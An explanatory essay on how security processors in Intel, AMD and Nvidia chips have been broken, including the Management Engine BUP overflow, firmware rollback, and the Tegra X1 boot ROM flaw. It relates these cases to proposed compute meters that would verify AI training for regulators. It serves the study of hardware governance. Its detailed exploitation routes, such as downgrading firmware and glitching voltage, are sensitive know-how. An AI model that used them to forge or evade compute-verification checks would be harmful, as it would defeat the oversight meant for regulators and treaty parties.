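# Broken security processors, from Intel's Management Engine to Nvidia's Tegra, and how long a compute meter could be trusted

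## What a security processor does and what a compute meter would ask of it

A security processor, which some makers call a security coprocessor, is a small processor inside a larger chip. It starts before the main processor, checks firmware, controls privileged functions, and holds keys and other secrets that the operating system cannot read. Firmware is low-level software that the chip's maker can update, unlike code fixed in the silicon. Most laptops and servers sold today contain a security processor, and so do the graphics chips on which companies train AI models. Researchers have broken security processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, some more than once, and have published the flaws.

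Several research groups want to build a compute meter into AI chips, which would count the computing done and report it in signed records. A regulator, or the other party to a treaty, could then check how much computing went into a model without seeing the model. The meter would probably depend on a security processor much like the existing ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests starting from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or from a processor already inside Nvidia's chips. But the chip's owner may gain from a false report, and security processors have their most uneven record in defending against owners.

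### How a chip starts

When the chip powers on, the security processor first runs the boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon at the factory. The boot ROM's main task is to load the next piece of software from a flash memory chip on the circuit board and check it before running it. The check is needed because flash memory is rewritable, so anyone who controls the machine can replace that software.

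The check relies on code signing, which lets a device confirm that software comes from the holder of a given key. The maker signs its firmware with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't use that key to produce a new one. An attacker could still supply forged firmware together with a forged public key, so makers fix a hash of the real key in the chip. A hash is a short fingerprint of a longer piece of data, and finding a second key with the same hash is infeasible. According to *faulTPM* (2023), the boot ROM in AMD's chips loads AMD's public key from flash, computes its hash and compares the result with a value in the ROM. If they match, it uses the key to verify the next stage. That stage verifies the one after it, and the main processor starts at some point in this sequence.

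Nothing checks the boot ROM itself. It is the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every later security check assumes.

The boot ROM needs some data that differs from chip to chip or becomes known only after manufacture. This data is stored in fuses, one-time programmable bits that hold keys, settings and minimum firmware versions. A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back. In an example from NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide, a set of fuses holding the value 1 can later hold 3 or 5, but not 4, because 4 would require a bit to return to 0.

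If researchers find a flaw in firmware, the maker signs and distributes a corrected version, which overwrites the old one in flash. A flaw in the boot ROM usually stays for the life of the chip, because the code is part of the circuit, though the maker can correct it in later batches. Intel (2022), in its white paper on the security of its engine, states that the boot ROM has "no patching mechanism". *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reports correspondence in which AMD confirmed the same of its on-chip boot loader.

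A firmware fix is incomplete by itself, because the old, flawed version still carries a valid signature and someone with access to the flash chip can put it back. Anti-rollback makes the chip refuse the older version. In Intel's design, the new firmware burns its security version number into fuses, and at the next start the chip compares that number with the version it finds in flash. Intel introduced this hardware check only with version 12 of its Management Engine, and left it to each computer manufacturer to enable.

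Rollback also threatens attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. If old firmware can read the signing key, it can sign a statement that it is new firmware. AMD's solution is to give each firmware version its own key, a scheme that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes in detail. Let *K* be a secret root value in the chip and *H* a one-way function, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. In outline, firmware version *v* receives the result of applying *H* to *K* 255 − *v* times. Version 3 can apply *H* once more to obtain the value for version 2, but it would have to reverse *H* to obtain the value for version 4. To check that a chip runs version 4, an outsider asks for a signature made with version 4's key. Intel adopted a similar scheme in version 16 of its engine. Both schemes depend on their root values staying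 secret, because anyone who has the root value can compute the key for every version, including versions that do not exist yet.

The same machinery supports trust recovery, which gives patched devices new keys after a compromise so that outsiders can trust their attestations again. Intel calls this TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the set of components on which security depends. Up to version 14 of Intel's engine, a patched computer had to fetch a new attestation key from Intel's servers. From version 15, the chip generates a new key and certificate itself when the firmware version increases.

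### Intel, AMD and Nvidia

Intel put its Management Engine in some business chipsets in 2006 and in all its chipsets from 2010. Intel later renamed it the Converged Security and Management Engine, or CSME. In the versions that Intel describes, the engine sits in the chipset beside the main processor and contains a 32-bit processor based on the 486 design, with its own memory, boot ROM and cryptographic hardware. Its operating system is based on Minix, a small Unix-like system. The engine helps start the rest of the platform, lets an IT department remotely control a computer that is switched off but plugged in, stores the keys for disk encryption, and protects copyrighted video on its way to the screen. Each of these jobs adds code that could contain mistakes.

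AMD introduced its Platform Security Processor in 2013 and now calls it the AMD Secure Processor. It is an ARM core inside the main chip, with its own memory, and the x86 cores that run Windows or Linux do not start without it. In AMD's server chips, it also supports Secure Encrypted Virtualization, a feature sold since 2016 that encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine in a cloud data centre. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) explains that only the Secure Processor has access to the memory keys, and that it signs the attestations that let a customer check the machine remotely.

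Nvidia's Tegra chips, which combine a main processor with graphics, power the Nintendo Switch and the Jetson boards used in robots. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes a boot ROM that checks the boot loader against a public key whose hash the device's manufacturer has fused into the chip. On Jetson Thor, a recent series, the fused value covers sixteen keys, and the manufacturer can revoke fifteen of them. Nvidia's graphics chips, a separate product line, contain several small processors that share the security work. In the Ampere generation, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* page, a privileged program verifies firmware after every reset before loading the other microcontrollers. The later H100, a data-centre chip for AI, has a Foundation Security Processor that verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip's resources.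 Another processor, SEC2, appears to produce the attestations. Nvidia has published so little about the design that Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to piece it together from driver code, patents and a post on Nvidia's developer forum.

### Outline of a compute meter

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a compute meter with four basic steps. A hardware counter records some measure of work, such as arithmetic operations or clock cycles. A security processor reads the counter. The processor then creates a record by signing the reading with a private key unique to the chip. An outside verifier, who received the matching public key before measurement began, checks the signature and adds the reading to those from other chips. The meter could be used to enforce rules such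 as the EU AI Act's, which impose extra duties once a model's training passes a threshold of computation.

Part of this chain already exists. An H100 can produce a signed attestation report with 64 measurement records that identify the chip's firmware and configuration. Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier checks the report. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values. A meter would add a running count of work, and that count would have to meet conditions that the present report does not.

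A compute meter needs accurate readings. AI chips already have performance counters for floating-point operations and memory traffic, but engineers built them for debugging, and the user can reset them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three metering architectures and rates reusing these counters as the cheapest and the weakest against an adversary. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), trust in a measurement depends partly on whether it is taken inside a protected enclosure. The security processor will sign whatever number reaches it, so signing does not correct a bad reading.

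The private key must stay secret, because anyone who copies it out of the chip can sign fake records on an ordinary computer, and those records will pass the verifier's signature check. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer a key that the chip generates internally to one that the factory copies in.

A meter also needs rollback protection, so that its owner cannot reinstall old firmware with a known flaw or wipe the count by cutting the power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save when the supply fails.

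Finally, it must be possible to restore trust in the meter after somebody finds a flaw. This requires both a patch and a new key that the old firmware could never have computed, because the verifier cannot tell whether the owner copied the old key before installing the patch.

Research on verification often assumes that these conditions hold. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which studies whether a chip's electricity use can reveal undeclared work, assumes that the operator cannot forge the readings of an external power meter. That is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but when the meter is inside a chip that the operator owns, most of the problem is whether anyone can forge the readings.

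### The owner as adversary

A laptop's security processor mostly protects its owner from other people. It keeps a thief from reading the disk and malware from infecting the firmware. The owner wants this protection to work, installs updates, and would be alarmed to find that someone had tampered with the machine. A compute meter would lose that cooperation because its job is to protect outsiders from the owner.

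The adversary in that case is a determined owner, someone who holds the chip legally, has time and money, and wants to defeat its protections. Such an owner can decline updates, rewrite the flash memory and ruin a few chips while practicing. The owner also controls the chip's power supply and can briefly disturb it so that the chip skips or corrupts an instruction, a technique called voltage glitching. If that instruction is the one that rejects an invalid signature, the boot ROM will run forged firmware even if its code has no mistakes. A thief with a stolen laptop could try this too, but would have only one machine and little time.

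Cloud computing lies between the two cases. The operator holds the hardware, and the customer does not fully trust the operator. AMD promoted its encrypted virtual machines as safe even from a malicious administrator at the data centre, and Buhren and Krachenfels tested that claim against an attacker who could reach the circuit board. Shen and Qin note that the standard threat model for this kind of product generally excludes physical attacks. For Nvidia's version, Gu and colleagues list opening the chip package to probe its wiring as out of scope. These exclusions suit a cloud company with a reputation to protect and customers to lose, but not a meter whose owner may be a state.

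Game consoles and copy protection are closer to a compute meter. A console maker sells the machine to a customer who may want to run pirated games, and the chip has to enforce the maker's rules in that customer's home for years. Intel's engine does similar work for film studios. After a compromise, Intel revokes the old keys, and content providers can stop streaming to computers that have not been updated, which gives owners who want the content a reason to update. A meter would need similar leverage. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a chip that stops or slows down when its licence runs out, so that the owner must keep renewing the licence and can be made to update.

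CNAS is fairly optimistic about existing hardware. It cites Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones, as highly reliable, and observes that leading AI chips already have many of the features a governance mechanism would need. But it concedes that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about the individual components, and add that putting them in a meter would make them a much bigger target. The iPhone is also a mixed precedent because most of its owners want the protection.

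### Four meanings of "broken"

A report that a security processor is "broken" can mean four different things. "Flaw found" means that someone, often the maker, has identified a mistake, though perhaps nobody yet knows how to exploit it. "Code execution shown" means that someone has run their own program on the security processor. "Keys extracted" means that someone has copied the chip's secret keys, which remain useful after the chip is patched or switched off. "Use at scale" means that people routinely apply the break to many devices, as buyers of modified consoles do.

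One event does not always lead to the next. Glitching can produce code execution even when no one has found a flaw in the code, and pirates can work at scale without extracting a key. The delays can also be long. AMD listed one flaw in 2021 with no technical details, and Shen and Qin turned it into code execution and then key extraction in 2026.

Whether a break spreads depends largely on how much work each additional chip takes. A model-wide break works on every chip of a given model with little extra effort, while a per-chip break requires physical work on each one. The difference may not matter to someone with a single console, but it would to an AI company with a hundred thousand chips. Soldering wires to every board costs money, halts work and is hard to hide from employees, whereas the company could deploy a software method overnight.

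Time to break is the interval from the first sale of a protected product to the first public demonstration that its protection fails. A notice of a flaw without a working demonstration does not count. Academics and hobbyists publish because publication is their reward, but a determined owner who had defeated a compute meter would have every reason to keep quiet. It may therefore have failed before the public date, so this measure can overstate how long the protection lasted.

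## Intel's Management Engine: unsigned code, 2009 to 2017

Intel's Management Engine was hard to study for its first ten years. Intel described the design in outline but did not release the code, and copying the firmware from a flash chip did not help much. Skochinsky (2012) listed the obstacles to reverse engineering in *Rootkit in your laptop*. The engine then used an ARC processor with an unusual instruction set, so Skochinsky wrote an add-on for a standard disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. In newer versions, Intel had also compressed the kernel with a Huffman code, which uses a table to replace common values with short strings of bits. Skochinsky could not find the decompression code, and the kernel was unreadable without the table.

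Besides its obscurity, the engine had a real protection in the boot ROM, which checked Intel's signature on the engine's code. Skochinsky had not managed to run his own program on the engine, and wrote that Intel "seems to have done a good job on security so far". He added that the firmware contained up to 5 megabytes of code even when compressed, and that someone could probably work out the Huffman table from the compressed data alone.

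Ermolov and Goryachy (2017), in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, counted three published flaws in the engine in twelve years, only one of which let an outsider run code on it. So few known flaws seemed to support the good opinion of the engine, but they may also mean that few people had looked.

### Three early flaws

The engine has too little memory of its own, so it uses part of the computer's main memory. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor, then locks that part so the operating system cannot access it. In *Introducing Ring -3 Rootkits*, Tereshkin and Wojtczuk (2009) found that Intel's Q35 chipset could expose the same memory at a second address, which the lock did not cover. They wrote their own code into the engine's working memory, and it ran even when the owner had switched remote management off. The title refers to a PC's numbered privilege levels, or "rings".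 The operating system's kernel runs in ring 0, and lower numbers mean more privilege.

The boot ROM had checked the engine's code at start-up, but nothing checked it again in the borrowed memory. The immediate remedy was a BIOS update, which Tereshkin and Wojtczuk dismissed because malware could reinstall the older BIOS without asking the user, with one extra reboot. Intel later encrypted the borrowed memory and had the engine compare a checksum whenever it fetched a page back.

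The second flaw was in Active Management Technology (AMT), the engine's remote-management feature. A company can set it up on a thousand new machines just by plugging them into its network. Each machine announces itself, and the engine accepts settings from a server with a suitable certificate from one of several commercial certificate authorities. Ververis (2010), in *Security Evaluation of Intel's Active Management Technology*, bought such a certificate for about 60 euros and took control of AMT on Fujitsu and Lenovo laptops with a rogue server. The attack worked even with AMT disabled in the BIOS settings. The certificate proved that the server's operator owned an internet domain, but the engine could not check whether the operator had any connection with the computer.

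The third flaw, CVE-2017-5689, became public in May 2017 and was a simple programming mistake. When an administrator logs in to AMT over the network, the engine computes the correct response to a challenge and compares it with the response it receives. The security firm Embedi explained in *Silent Bob is Silent* that the engine compared only as many characters as the visitor's response contained. An empty response passed because there was nothing to compare. An attacker could then control the computer's screen and keyboard or boot it from another disk image. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

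Neither AMT flaw let an outsider run new code on the engine, and none of the three flaws defeated the signature check in the boot ROM. The code injected in 2009 disappeared at every restart because the ROM would have rejected altered firmware in flash, as Skochinsky and Corna pointed out in *Intel ME*, a December 2017 talk.

### A familiar processor

In 2015 Intel rebuilt the engine for version 11, replacing the ARC processor with an x86 core and adopting an operating system based on Minix. Researchers could now use the mature tools they already had for PC software. Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies recovered the missing Huffman tables and published a program that unpacks the firmware. That removed both obstacles that had stopped Skochinsky.

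Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, published in August 2017, described how the engine starts. The boot ROM checks a signature and loads a small program from flash, which verifies the kernel and a process called BUP, short for "bring-up". The kernel then starts BUP, which prepares the hardware, lets the main processor start, and launches the engine's other processes.

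The researchers also found an off switch, a setting labelled "High Assurance Platform" that makes BUP stop before it launches the rest of the engine. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for equipment makers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme. Many owners had wanted a switch like this for years because they regarded the engine as a risk they had not asked for.

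Some owners had already found another way to limit the engine. They could not erase all its firmware, because a computer shuts down after about thirty minutes if the engine finds no validly signed firmware. But Intel had signed the parts of the firmware separately and had not signed the table that listed them. Corna wrote a tool that deletes most of the parts and keeps the few needed at start-up. According to Skochinsky and Corna, it reduced one generation of firmware from 5 megabytes to 84 kilobytes. Each remaining part still passed its signature check, and the chip did not check whether any parts were missing. If a compute meter were a separate part of the firmware, the chip would need to check that it was present, or the owner could delete the meter and keep a working chip.

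### An unsigned file

Intel had signed almost everything the engine used, so Ermolov and Goryachy looked for exceptions. One idea was to replace the flash chip with a device that supplied genuine firmware during the signature check and different firmware afterwards. This failed because the engine read the data before verifying it and, on any later read, checked that it had not changed. The engine's file system looked more promising. It is stored on the same flash chip, and many privileged processes keep their settings there.

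Of those processes, BUP was the most attractive target. It runs on every platform, handles a large amount of configuration data and can create other processes. It also verifies those processes and sets their privileges, and it could give a new process more privileges than its own.

One of the files that BUP reads holds settings for the Trace Hub, a debugging device. The file had no signature, probably because it came from the tool that computer manufacturers use to adjust the firmware for their products. BUP set aside a fixed amount of memory for the file, then looked up the file's size and copied in the whole file without checking that it would fit. If the file was too long, the excess overwrote the neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow.

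A signature on the file would have kept outsiders from changing it, and a length check would have made an oversized file harmless. Intel's signature on BUP guaranteed only that the code, including its mistakes, came from Intel.

### Why the protections did not stop it

The overflow happened on the stack, where a program keeps temporary data next to the addresses it will return to when each function finishes. An attacker who overwrites a return address can decide what the program does next. The technique is old, and the engine had two standard defences against it.

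The first was a stack cookie, a random number placed between a function's temporary data and its return address. The function checks the number before returning, and the process stops if it has changed. The researchers couldn't predict the number because it came from a hardware random number generator, and the engine would not start if that generator failed.

However, the engine checks the cookie only when the function ends, and BUP was still copying the file when the overflow occurred. It copied in small blocks and looked up the destination again for each one. The information it used to find the destination was at the bottom of the same stack, where the overflow could reach it, so one block could change where the next one went. This let the researchers write anywhere in BUP's memory and take control before the check. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* suggests that Intel's programmers had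 copied this roundabout way of reading a file from another module, where it served a purpose.

The second defence was a non-executable stack, meaning the processor will not run anything stored there as code. The researchers got around it with return-oriented programming, in which an attacker supplies a list of addresses, rather than new instructions, to string together fragments of code already in the program. The engine did not randomise where its code sat in memory, so the researchers knew where to find the fragments. Since BUP could create processes, they could use the fragments to load an unsigned module with the highest privileges.

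### Red unlock

Chip makers build debugging connections into their products so that their engineers can pause a processor and inspect its memory. These connections should be closed on a finished product. With control of BUP, Ermolov and Goryachy could switch on a mode called "red unlock", which opened all of these connections in Intel's chipset, including the one to the engine's processor.

One oversized file let them follow the engine's code as it ran and read the memory of every process. They could also control about fifty devices inside the chipset, most of which the main processor could not reach. They copied the boot ROM, which in August they had said no publicly known method could read. They also extracted some of the platform's keys and turned on AMT in computers sold without it. This was both code execution and key extraction, two of the four meanings of "broken" given earlier.

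Red unlock made the flaw more useful than ordinary code execution would have, because it let researchers study a closed system at leisure. They could now inspect the boot ROM, and a flaw in it, CVE-2019-0090, became known in 2019.

### The advisory

The researchers reported the overflow to Intel on 27 June 2017. Intel acknowledged it on 17 July, paid a bounty on 28 July, and published its advisory, INTEL-SA-00086, on 20 November, just under five months after the report. The full talk followed at the Black Hat Europe conference on 6 December. In the meantime Intel had reviewed the rest of the engine's code and found more mistakes, so the advisory from Intel (2017) covered eight entries in the public CVE catalogue of flaws:

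| What the flaw allowed | CVE entries | Severity (of 10) | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the engine | 2017-5705, 5706, 5707 | 8.2 | Local |
| Reading privileged content from an unauthorised process | 2017-5708, 5709, 5710 | 7.5 | Local |
| Running code with AMT's privileges, over the network | 2017-5712 | 7.2 | Remote administrator login |
| Running code with AMT's privileges, locally | 2017-5711 | 6.7 | Local |

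Ermolov and Goryachy found the flaws in the first row, which has one entry each for the engine in PCs, its counterpart in servers and its counterpart in some Atom, Pentium and Celeron chips. These flaws affected version 11 of the engine, used in the sixth to eighth generations of Intel's Core processors and the Xeon server chips of the same period. Intel later extended its list of affected processors back to the first Core generation, because the two AMT flaws also existed in older business computers. It planned no update for the oldest of these computers, which it no longer supported.

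How easily an attacker could exploit the main flaw depended on the computer's manufacturer. Intel explains on a support page that if the manufacturer had write-protected the flash memory as recommended, an attacker needed physical access to the flash chip. Otherwise, control of the operating system's kernel was enough. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* reports that many manufacturers had failed to set the protection. Owners also had to get the fix from the manufacturer, because each manufacturer had customised the firmware and Intel could not issue a single update.

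Installing the new firmware was only part of the repair. Intel warned that an attacker could impersonate the engine, which would undermine attestation. The Register's *Intel finds critical holes in secret Management Engine* quoted Matthew Garrett, a security researcher at Google, as saying "all your remote attestation credentials are toast". Intel therefore told customers to update a second piece of software as well, so that their computers would receive new platform keys. Recovering trust this way relied on millions of owners being willing to take part.

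### Old firmware with a valid signature

Intel's update corrected the overflow, but the flawed versions could still run. When a computer with version 11 starts, the boot ROM checks Intel's signature but not the version, so the flawed releases still pass. Positive Technologies (2017) stated on the day of the talk that exploitation was still possible after the update, because anyone able to write to the engine's flash memory could restore a vulnerable version.

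Intel could not add the missing check to the boot ROM with a further update. The off switch did not help either, because the engine runs BUP, which contains the flaw, before it stops. Intel had fixed one overflow, but Ermolov and Goryachy added that the patched firmware still kept the vulnerable destination information on the stack, where it had made the overflow so powerful.

Tereshkin and Wojtczuk had made the same point about the BIOS in 2009. Unless the hardware refuses old firmware, a device is only as secure against someone who has physical possession of it as the least secure version its maker ever signed for it. That would be a close to fatal flaw in a compute meter, because its owner has a reason to install an older version.

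### Criminals study the engine

In February 2022 somebody leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang with suspected links to Russian intelligence. Eclypsium's *Conti Targets Critical Firmware*, an analysis published that June, found that the gang had been probing the engine's interface for undocumented commands and new flaws. The gang aimed to use the engine to rewrite the computer's BIOS or to plant code beneath the operating system, where antivirus software could not detect it. The chats indicated that the gang had working demonstration code about nine months before the analysis appeared.

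This is good evidence of interest in such attacks but weaker evidence that they took place. Eclypsium identified no new flaws in the leak and no victims attacked in this way, although it expected attacks to follow. INTEL-SA-00086 is on a list of known flaws that such a gang would probably try, but Eclypsium compiled that list, not Conti. Eclypsium also sells firmware security products, which gives it some reason to emphasise the danger, but its figures on patching are still useful. On one working network, 72 per cent of devices remained open to flaws in a later Intel advisory, even though their owners had every reason to want the fix. This was because organisations update this firmware much less often than their other software.

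### Owners put the flaw to use

People modifying their own computers have made the best-documented use of the 2017 flaw. Many manufacturers enable Boot Guard, an Intel feature that lets a machine start only with a BIOS signed by the manufacturer. The manufacturer burns its key information into fuses, and the engine enforces the rule. This blocks coreboot, an open-source replacement for the BIOS, on most ThinkPad laptops made since about 2013.

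Mate Kukri, a coreboot developer, wrote a tool called deguard that removes the restriction on computers with version 11 of the engine. Coreboot's *Intel BootGuard bypass on Skylake/Kabylake* explains that the tool downgrades the engine to a vulnerable version and then exploits BUP. The fuses cannot change, but the engine works from a copy of their contents in memory, and the tool replaces that copy with one in which Boot Guard is off. The owner has to open the machine and rewrite its flash chip. The method needs no new research for each chip, only configuration data for each model of computer, so it is much closer to a model-wide break than to a per-chip one.

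Libreboot, a project that distributes ready-made versions of coreboot, adopted the tool in September 2024 for a small Dell desktop, the OptiPlex 3050 Micro, and soon afterwards for the ThinkPad T480. *Introduction to deguard* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, presented it to other developers the following March. coreboot's *Lenovo ThinkPad T470s/T480/T480s/T580/X280* covers five laptop models that need it. More than eight years after Intel's patch, Libreboot was still adding such machines, including the ThinkPad X270 in February 2026 and the OptiPlex 3040 Micro in March.

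The people doing this do not regard themselves as attackers. Libreboot calls Boot Guard an attack on free software and tells its readers that when Intel talks about security, "they mean their security, not yours". These users bought their computers and want to decide what runs on them, and the old signed firmware is more useful for that than the patched version.

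## Nvidia's Tegra chips: boot ROM flaws and an attempted repair, 2018 to 2025

In April 2018, a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip became public. Nvidia could not replace the faulty code because it was in the boot ROM, whereas Intel could replace the code that mishandled its unsigned settings file. The X1 powers the original Nintendo Switch, a games console released in March 2017, and Nvidia's Shield TV, a set-top box from 2015. Anyone with the device and a USB cable could take over the chip before it checked any software. Nintendo and Nvidia later tried to rebuild the console's security around a second processor in the same chip, but hackers defeated that repair within months.

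### A rescue mode on every chip

The flaw, CVE-2018-6242, is better known as Fusée Gelée, the name Katherine Temkin gave it. Temkin belonged to ReSwitched, a group that studied the Switch. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traced the flaw to the chip's recovery mode, which lets a factory load the first software onto a new device or revive one whose storage is corrupt. The boot ROM enters this mode when it finds no valid boot loader in storage, or when somebody holds certain buttons at power-on. It then waits for commands over USB.

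Nvidia left recovery mode enabled on every production device, but the boot ROM was supposed to accept only commands signed with the device maker's key. This meant that only Nvidia's factories could revive a dead Shield TV by the official route. In *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, Lu (2022) was trying to repair one and used the Fusée Gelée exploit instead.

The boot ROM loaded a whole command and its attached program into memory before it checked the signature. It would not run an unsigned program, so this did no harm by itself, but it let an attacker fill a large area of memory with anything they liked.

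The mistake that got the program running was in the code for routine USB requests, such as a computer asking a device for its status. Each request states the longest reply the computer will accept. Under the USB standard, the device should send that much or as much as it has, whichever is less. A status reply is two bytes long. The boot ROM followed the rule for most requests, but for three it copied the full stated length, which could be as high as 65,535 bytes. The code compared the stated length with the available length only after the copy, and for these three requests it had already set the two equal.

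The oversized copy ran past the end of its buffer and overwrote the stack, including the return addresses. Most of the copied data came from the memory that held the attacker's unsigned program, so the attacker could choose the return address and send the processor into that program. Limiting those three copies to the true length of the reply would have prevented the attack.

Intel's Management Engine had a stack cookie and a non-executable stack, which Ermolov and Goryachy needed some ingenuity to get around. The Tegra X1's boot ROM had neither, and it did not randomise its memory layout. Temkin supposed that Nvidia had left out the usual defences to keep the code simple and save scarce memory.

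The flaw was much worse because the overflow happened before the boot ROM applied its lock-outs. The ROM applies these just before it hands over to the next program, including ones that block access to the keys in the fuses and hide the ROM's own code. An attacker's program running before then could read the fuses, copy the boot ROM, and start the main processor at its highest level of privilege.

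The break also left no trace. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains that the owner has to repeat the procedure over USB at every start, but that it need not touch the console's built-in storage. An owner could run Linux one day and Nintendo's software the next, and Nintendo's software could not detect that Linux had run. If a compute meter had a flaw like this, the chip could produce a genuine attestation after a normal restart, and the outside verifier would learn nothing about what had run before.

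### Why no update could reach the consoles already sold

Nvidia had foreseen that its boot ROM might need corrections, so the X1 has a small number of fuses that can hold patches, which the ROM applies to itself as it starts. But at the end of production the manufacturer burns another fuse to mark the device as finished, which closes access to the patch fuses. For devices already in consumers' hands, Temkin therefore proposed only telling people about the flaw so they could move to other devices if possible.

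Closing the patch fuses was reasonable, because an attacker who briefly controlled a chip with open fuses might have been able to weaken its boot ROM permanently. But it also meant that Nvidia could repair only the chips it had not yet shipped. A factory could add a patch to those chips before burning the last fuse, or Nvidia could correct the ROM in a new version of the chip. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch as an example of an unpatchable root of trust and notes that only newly manufactured consoles could get the fix.

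The one partial exception was Cisco (2018), which used the X1 in some of its own products and released software updates that permanently disabled recovery mode. The faulty code stayed in the ROM, but nobody could reach it any more. This worked because Cisco's customers wanted protection from intruders and so had no reason to refuse the update, whereas a Switch owner who wanted to run unapproved software would not install one.

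The later consoles were much harder to break. jpeisach (2025) notes in *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* that they need a modification chip, a small circuit that the owner solders to the board, and that Nvidia added protections against those too. Team Xecuter, a group that sold such products, made an implant for the Switch that repeats a voltage glitch at every start. Nvidia's correction turned a model-wide break into a per-chip break. A hobbyist with a soldering iron could still break a later console, but a cable and a free program were no longer enough.

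### The race of April 2018

Several groups found Fusée Gelée independently, even though the boot ROM hides its own code. According to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of the X1's successor, researchers used voltage glitching to make a Switch skip the instruction that locks the boot ROM, and then read out the code. Others used the same technique to skip the signature check on the boot loader, which plutoo, derrek and naehrwert had discussed at a conference in December 2017.

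Glitching breaks one chip at a time, but the code the researchers extracted this way contained a flaw that allowed an easier attack on every Switch. A compute meter's designers might be right that glitching a hundred thousand chips is impractical, yet overlook what an attacker could learn from glitching one.

Anyone who had the code could spot the mistake fairly quickly. fail0verflow, a group that had worked on earlier consoles, called the bug "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it". The group had told Google about the flaw, because Tegra chips are also used in Android devices, and had promised not to publish for 90 days, until 25 April 2018. Temkin planned to publish on 15 June, or sooner if another group released the exploit.

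Both also had a commercial rival in mind. Team Xecuter had advertised a product that would unlock the Switch, and Temkin thought it probably relied on the same flaw or an equivalent one. She argued that publishing would tell the devices' owners what the people selling access already knew. fail0verflow had been reluctant to release exploits because people might use them for piracy, but it expected a "piracy modchip team" to act first if nobody else did.

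Somebody leaked the flaw on 23 April, two days before fail0verflow's deadline. fail0verflow then published its own exploit, along with a version of Linux for the Switch. Warren reported two detailed exploits that week in *Nintendo's Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games*, and noted that hackers had shown Linux on the console in February.

Every Switch that existed in April 2018 had the flaw. As far as Temkin could tell, the X1's predecessors had it too, and the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2018-6242*, covers some Tegra processors from before 2016. The Switch had been on sale for almost fourteen months by then. fail0verflow must have known of the flaw by late January, when its 90 days began, so at least one group had kept the break private for a fifth of the time the console had been on sale. fail0verflow also mentioned in a footnote that the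 boot ROM contained many bugs, several of which more than one person had found.

### Moving trust to a second processor

Nintendo could not keep owners from running their own programs on the flawed consoles, but it could still try to protect its own software. People who wanted a modified version of Nintendo's system that could run the console's games needed the keys that decrypt each new release. If Nintendo could put those keys somewhere the boot ROM flaw did not expose, owners would have to choose between the old releases and an unmodified console.

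It found such a place in the Tegra Security Coprocessor, or TSEC, which normally handles copy protection on the video cable. hexkyz and SciresM (2021), who both took part in what followed, give the most detailed account of it in *Je Ne Sais Quoi*. The TSEC is based on Falcon, a small processor that Nvidia designed for its graphics chips and reused for many jobs inside them. The firmware lock on Nvidia's graphics cards also relies on Falcon processors.

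Most Falcons are ordinary controllers. A few, including the TSEC, also have a cryptographic unit with 64 secret values, which probably sit in fuses. These Falcons can run in three security modes:

| Mode | Code that can run | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-secure | Anything the host processor uploads | The host can see and control everything |
| Light secure | Code to which a heavy secure program has handed over | As above, with extra rights to use memory outside the Falcon |
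| Heavy secure | Only code signed by Nvidia | The Falcon can use its secrets, and the host can no longer look inside |

Unlike the X1's boot processor, which starts from a boot ROM, a Falcon waits for the host to upload a program. The program begins in non-secure mode. When it jumps into a block of code marked as secure, the hardware switches to a hidden secure ROM and blocks the host from accessing the Falcon's memory. The secure ROM checks the block's signature and, if the signature is valid, lets the block run in heavy secure mode.

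The cryptographic unit also controls how programs may use each secret. A program can read some secrets, can encrypt data with others without seeing them, and can neither read nor directly use the rest. Nvidia patented an operation for this last group under the title "Providing secure access to a secret". The hardware encrypts the running program's signature with the secret and gives the program the result as a key. Each program has a different signature and so gets a different key, and a forged program gets the wrong one. AMD's scheme of giving each firmware version its own key, described earlier, has a similar purpose.

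Before 2018 the Switch used the TSEC only to produce a key unique to each console. Someone who read the fuses with a microscope would still need to run Nvidia's signed program to get that key. Once Fusée Gelée gave hackers control of the chip, they ran the program and copied the key. vbe0201 writes in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that people then saw little reason to study the TSEC further.

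Version 6.2.0 of the console's firmware began requiring the boot processor to hand control to the TSEC early in the start-up. The TSEC checked the state of the chip's clocks, memory controller and power management for irregularities. If it found none, it halted the boot processor and decrypted Nintendo's boot loader with a key from its own secrets. It then altered the boot processor's memory so that the processor could resume only inside the decrypted boot loader.

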